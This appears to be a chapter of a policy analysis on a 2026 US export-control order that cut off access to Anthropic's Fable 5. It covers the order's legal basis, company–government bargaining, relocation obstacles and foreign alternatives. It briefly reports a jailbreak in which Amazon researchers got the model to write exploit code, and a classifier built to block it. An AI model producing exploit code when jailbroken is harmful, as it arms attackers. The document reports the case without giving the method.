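The export law probably doesn't cover people who use a model over the internet. The department said in published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software isn't an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought the law didn't already cover it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that someone who sends Fable 5 a question never sees its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. The government might reply that a rival can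 copy some of a model's abilities by training on its answers. But the regulations don't treat giving a foreign national a finished program as a deemed export, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thought the order had a plausible legal framework, unlike the Pentagon's designation. Export law covers information needed to make or use controlled items, and some of a model's answers, such as working attack code, might qualify. Even if they did, that would be a weak basis for blocking every answer to every foreigner. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, but the department lifted the controls a week later.

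### What Anthropic said and what it agreed to

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any bypass. Anthropic said no developer could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so the same standard would stop every leading company from releasing anything. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

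Anthropic's later tests support its claim about the danger. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to write code that exploited one of the flaws, and every other model Anthropic tried could write the same code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic chose the tests and had an interest in the result. But Katie Moussouris, a security executive whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, also thought the government had overreacted, because the researchers had asked the kind of questions people ask when defending software.

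The administration's case was partly about Anthropic's attitude. A source familiar with its thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had "moved to fix or pause access". In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the department's export control bureau, told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own assessment of the risk and "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026). He also said other departments hadn't formally reviewed the decision, because the rules for this kind of letter don't require them to.

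Anthropic then made the requested change by training a new classifier, a small AI system that checks requests and answers. The classifier blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also stopped more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic promised the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It also agreed to work on a voluntary security standard for the industry.

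Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and access resumed the next day. In his letter, he reserved the right to reimpose them if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that the letter gave no criteria for doing so and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

The government demanded a change to a product and got it within three weeks. Complying was fairly easy, since Anthropic could add a classifier without retraining Fable 5, and the company already wanted to prevent the misuse that worried officials. The episode is therefore a poor guide to what Anthropic would do if the department used the same power to demand something the company opposed on principle, such as help with mass surveillance.

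### Whether the shutdown put pressure on the government

Anthropic had resisted withdrawing the models, and it shut them down to obey the order, not as a threat. But the shutdown cut off Americans as well as foreigners, so more people in the United States had a reason to object, whether or not Anthropic intended that.

Within two days, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the department to lift the controls. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick questions and expressed concern about the effect on users in the United States and abroad, in Members of Congress' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). The order also undercut the administration's programme to sell American AI to allies. Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, said in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*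 (2026) that the order showed the strategy behind that programme no longer mattered to decision-makers.

The sequence in which access returned suggests that the loss to American defenders mattered. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. The public had to wait longer for Fable 5, although it had more safeguards.

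The evidence that the government gave way is much weaker. Officials had asked Anthropic to take the models down, so the shutdown gave them what they wanted. The controls were still in place when the first round of talks ended on 16 June, after the security experts had published their letter. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that officials said they would lift the restrictions once Anthropic had dealt with their concerns. They did so after it had built the new classifier. In September Lutnick said of Anthropic, "They've done what we asked" (Axios, *Lutnick*, 2026). He had a motive to describe it that way, but the terms for lifting the restrictions support his account.

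The protests may have made officials settle sooner, but there is no sign that they won Anthropic better terms. The government neither promised clearer rules nor gave up the power to issue another such order, as it probably would have if the shutdown had forced a retreat. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't cooperate. OpenAI had already limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model on 26 June, at the government's request.

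Anthropic was also under more pressure than the government. Its customers could still use its older models, or switch to OpenAI, so each day offline helped its rivals more than it hurt the country. It had filed confidentially to go public, and *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) argues that open hostility with the administration could have hindered that.

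### Britain's offers

By June, British officials had been trying for months to attract Anthropic. In March, soon after the Pentagon's designation, London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, wrote to Amodei to praise the company's steadfastness. City AM headlined its report *Sadiq Khan invites Anthropic to move to London*, but the letter offered help to "expand operations further" in the city. The national government then drew up its own proposals, which included a larger London office and a dual listing, which would let investors trade Anthropic's shares in London as well as New York. The prime minister's office supported the work, according to City AM's *UK eyes London expansion for Anthropic after US defence clash*.

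In April Anthropic announced new London offices with room for 800 people, about four times its staff there. It later filed to go public in the United States. Rowan Wilkinson, a researcher at the think tank Chatham House, told Shehadi in *Anthropic expands in London as it looks beyond Pentagon dispute* that Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon may have sped up the expansion. She also raised the question of whether the expansion was a signal to Washington. But she thought it could have happened within a few years anyway, because London has skilled staff and low corporation tax.

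Neither the offers nor the new offices would have put Anthropic beyond the US government's reach. A London branch gives foreign researchers somewhere to work if they can't get American visas. But the June order applied to all foreign nationals, wherever they were, so it would have kept most of the London staff away from Fable 5 too.

Moving the headquarters to Britain would also have given Anthropic a new home government with strong powers of its own. Apple received its secret British order while based in California. A company with its leaders and main assets in London would find such an order harder to resist.

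### What would have to move

An AI developer needs more than an office and a legal address, and most of what it needs belongs to other people or is subject to American controls.

| What would have to move | Who controls it | How the US government could prevent or limit the move |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The developer | Require an export licence |
| Staff | The employees | Restrict what they may share with foreign colleagues |
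| Chips | Manufacturers and cloud companies | Require a licence to ship them abroad |
| Data centres | Mostly cloud companies and landlords | It wouldn't need to, because buildings and power lines can't move |
| Investors' money | Shareholders | Tax the company as American; review a sale to foreigners |
| Customers | The customers | Bar agencies and defence contractors from buying |

The weights are physically the easiest to move because they are a file, but the government has its strongest legal case for blocking their export. Rozenshtein calls them "the cleanest fit" for export controls because they are the technology itself. The arguments against the June order concern users who never receive the weights, and wouldn't help a company sending the weights to its own computers in London. No general rule currently requires a licence for this, since the Trump administration dropped a Biden-era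 rule on weights, but the department could require one immediately by sending another letter.

A developer could leave the weights behind and train a new model abroad. It would need its researchers to come with it, and the government might argue that their training methods were controlled technology too. American employees can leave the country freely, but many have families and mortgages in California, and rivals there would offer them jobs. Foreign employees might be more willing to go, because an order that bars them from their own company's best models gives them a reason to work elsewhere. Rozenshtein warns that repeated use of this power would make it hard for American developers to hire foreign talent.

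The shortage of computing power abroad is a bigger obstacle. The United States and China together hold 90% of the world's computing power, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI cited in *Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk* (Nolan, 2026). Every other country would therefore be competing for the remaining tenth. Britain also has expensive electricity, which was one reason OpenAI abandoned a large data centre project in north-east England in April.

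Investors would have to agree to the move. One of them, Amazon, has put in at least $13 billion and also sells Anthropic computing power. American tax law generally keeps treating a relocated company as American if its old shareholders own at least 80% of the new parent and it does little business in the new country. Anthropic would also still be subject to American law if it kept its American customers, just as Windscribe would be subject to Canadian law if it left Canada but kept its customers there.

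### How computing contracts tie a company down

Anthropic's filing in early November disclosed about $895 billion in commitments for computing power, running until 2045 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s $895 Billion in Infrastructure Commitments Run Through 2045*, 2026). An amendment on 10 November raised the total to $900.9 billion, of which $70.7 billion falls due within a year of 30 September (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026). That $70.7 billion is about one and a half times Anthropic's annualised revenue in June.

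Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion in commitments is conditional or can be terminated, which leaves roughly $680 billion that is harder to escape. An earlier version of the prospectus described at least $518 billion of spending with six partners, largely under contracts that Anthropic can't cancel, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* (2026).

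Anthropic owes this money wherever it has its headquarters, so the payments add to the cost of leaving only if it can't use the computers afterward. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer owes 70 for a year's computing and earns 100 with it, for a profit of 30. If it moves abroad and the government stops it from running its models on American machines, it still owes the 70 and must spend another 70 on replacements. It then loses 40 instead of making 30, so the move costs it 70. A developer that rented by the month could cancel the old machines and would lose only the cost of moving.

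Not all the computing has to be in the United States, and the commitments don't prevent Anthropic from using machines elsewhere. But in November 2025 it announced a $50 billion plan for data centres in Texas and New York, and it now plans to set up data centres of its own, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. This resembles the obsolescing bargain Vernon described for mines and refineries, with the home government in the stronger position.

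The contracts also give Anthropic allies. Its suppliers expect hundreds of billions of dollars from it, so they would lose heavily if the government crippled it. Similar alliances helped Kennecott in Chile. But Amazon also had a large stake in Anthropic, and Amazon's report led to the June order.

A threat to build the next data centre abroad is more believable than a threat to move the company, because Anthropic hasn't yet spent the money for that data centre. If it built abroad, the federal government would lose future jobs and tax revenue, as in Lindblom's account of business influence. In public, Anthropic has used its investments to win favour instead of making threats. At a meeting of G20 ministers in September, its co-founder Tom Brown praised a post by Trump supporting data centres and said data centres produced jobs and taxes.

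### Manus and the Chinese government

A Chinese company did move, and its home government still acted against it. The start-up behind Manus, an AI agent that carries out tasks such as research with little supervision, was founded in China. It moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 and cut most of its staff in China. That December, Meta agreed to buy it for a reported $2 billion or more.

In January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the sale complied with Chinese rules on exports, technology transfer and overseas investment. In March the *Financial Times* reported that the authorities had barred two of the founders from leaving China. The state planning agency prohibited the acquisition in April and told the parties to undo it.

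Manus should have been unusually easy to move. It had a small staff and ran largely on other companies' models, so it had no huge training data centres to abandon. The Chinese government didn't stop it from going to Singapore, but intervened when an American company tried to buy it. The government could intervene because the founders were Chinese citizens and the company had developed its early technology in China.

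The US government has less power over individuals. It can't simply forbid a company's founders to travel because it dislikes a sale, and the founders could challenge a travel ban in independent courts. But it can review foreign purchases of American companies, and the June order gave it a precedent for controlling a model by letter. A developer that left with its weights and know-how would be taking what its home government most wanted to keep.

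### Foreign governments look for other suppliers

The June order was aimed at Anthropic, but it also cut off customers in allied countries who had no part in the dispute. On 14 June Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said the shutdown was something that could happen "with overreliance on certain models", as quoted in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI developer Cohere, said the shutdown had "woken everyone up" to the danger of depending on one supplier. Gomez has a commercial interest in that conclusion, because Cohere sells models that it cannot switch off and that customers run in their own data centres, some of them disconnected from the internet.

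Much of the search for alternatives began before the order, which gave the governments involved a vivid example to cite but can't have caused plans they had already made. Canada and Germany formed an alliance on AI and other technology in February. Britain announced a £40 million state-backed AI research lab in March, though Anthropic's computing bill for the next year is more than a thousand times that amount. In April, Cohere agreed to buy the German developer Aleph Alpha. In early June, the EU launched its plan to reduce dependence on foreign technology, which includes a large expansion of data centres and chip production.

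Some Europeans thought their politicians were reading too much into the order. Théodore Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, argues in *The Anthropic episode* (2026) that the US wasn't deliberately using a "kill switch" against Europe. That seems right about the motive, since Americans lost access too. But a hospital in Lyon that had built its systems on Fable 5 would have lost access whatever the motive.

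Strict American export controls have encouraged foreign competitors before. William Reinsch, who once ran the Commerce Department's export controls, cites night vision equipment, commercial satellites and encryption as examples in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*. Foreign products may be worse at first, but buyers prefer them to nothing. For AI, the quickest substitute may be a Chinese model that anyone can download. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios that such models would be attractive for some uses, but that no other country was close enough in chips or data centres to make the US government reconsider.

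If these alternatives improve, American developers will find it harder to influence foreign governments by threatening to leave. In the bargaining model's first example (V = 10, D = 8, s = 0.2), a threat to leave could work. But if a domestic supplier halved the harm from the developer's departure, D, to 4 and doubled the substitutes' share, s, to 0.4, the government would lose nothing overall from the departure. It would then have no reason to give way.

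The order weakened threats to leave even where no good substitute exists yet. A company that threatens to leave is also offering to stay if the government drops its demand. Anthropic can no longer be sure it could keep that offer, because Washington could cut off the same customers anyway. The Canadian or French government may therefore decide that it needs a backup whatever the company does, and once it has one, the company's departure matters less.

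American developers could try to reassure foreign governments by giving them a copy of a model to run themselves. But the developer would lose most of its power to withdraw, and the US government could refuse to let the weights leave the country. Cohere and Mistral can make the same offer without US permission, if their models are good enough for the work. Foreign governments will probably depend on American models for some years for tasks that only those models can handle, such as the advanced security work that Mythos 5 does, and will have to take seriously a threat to withdraw them.
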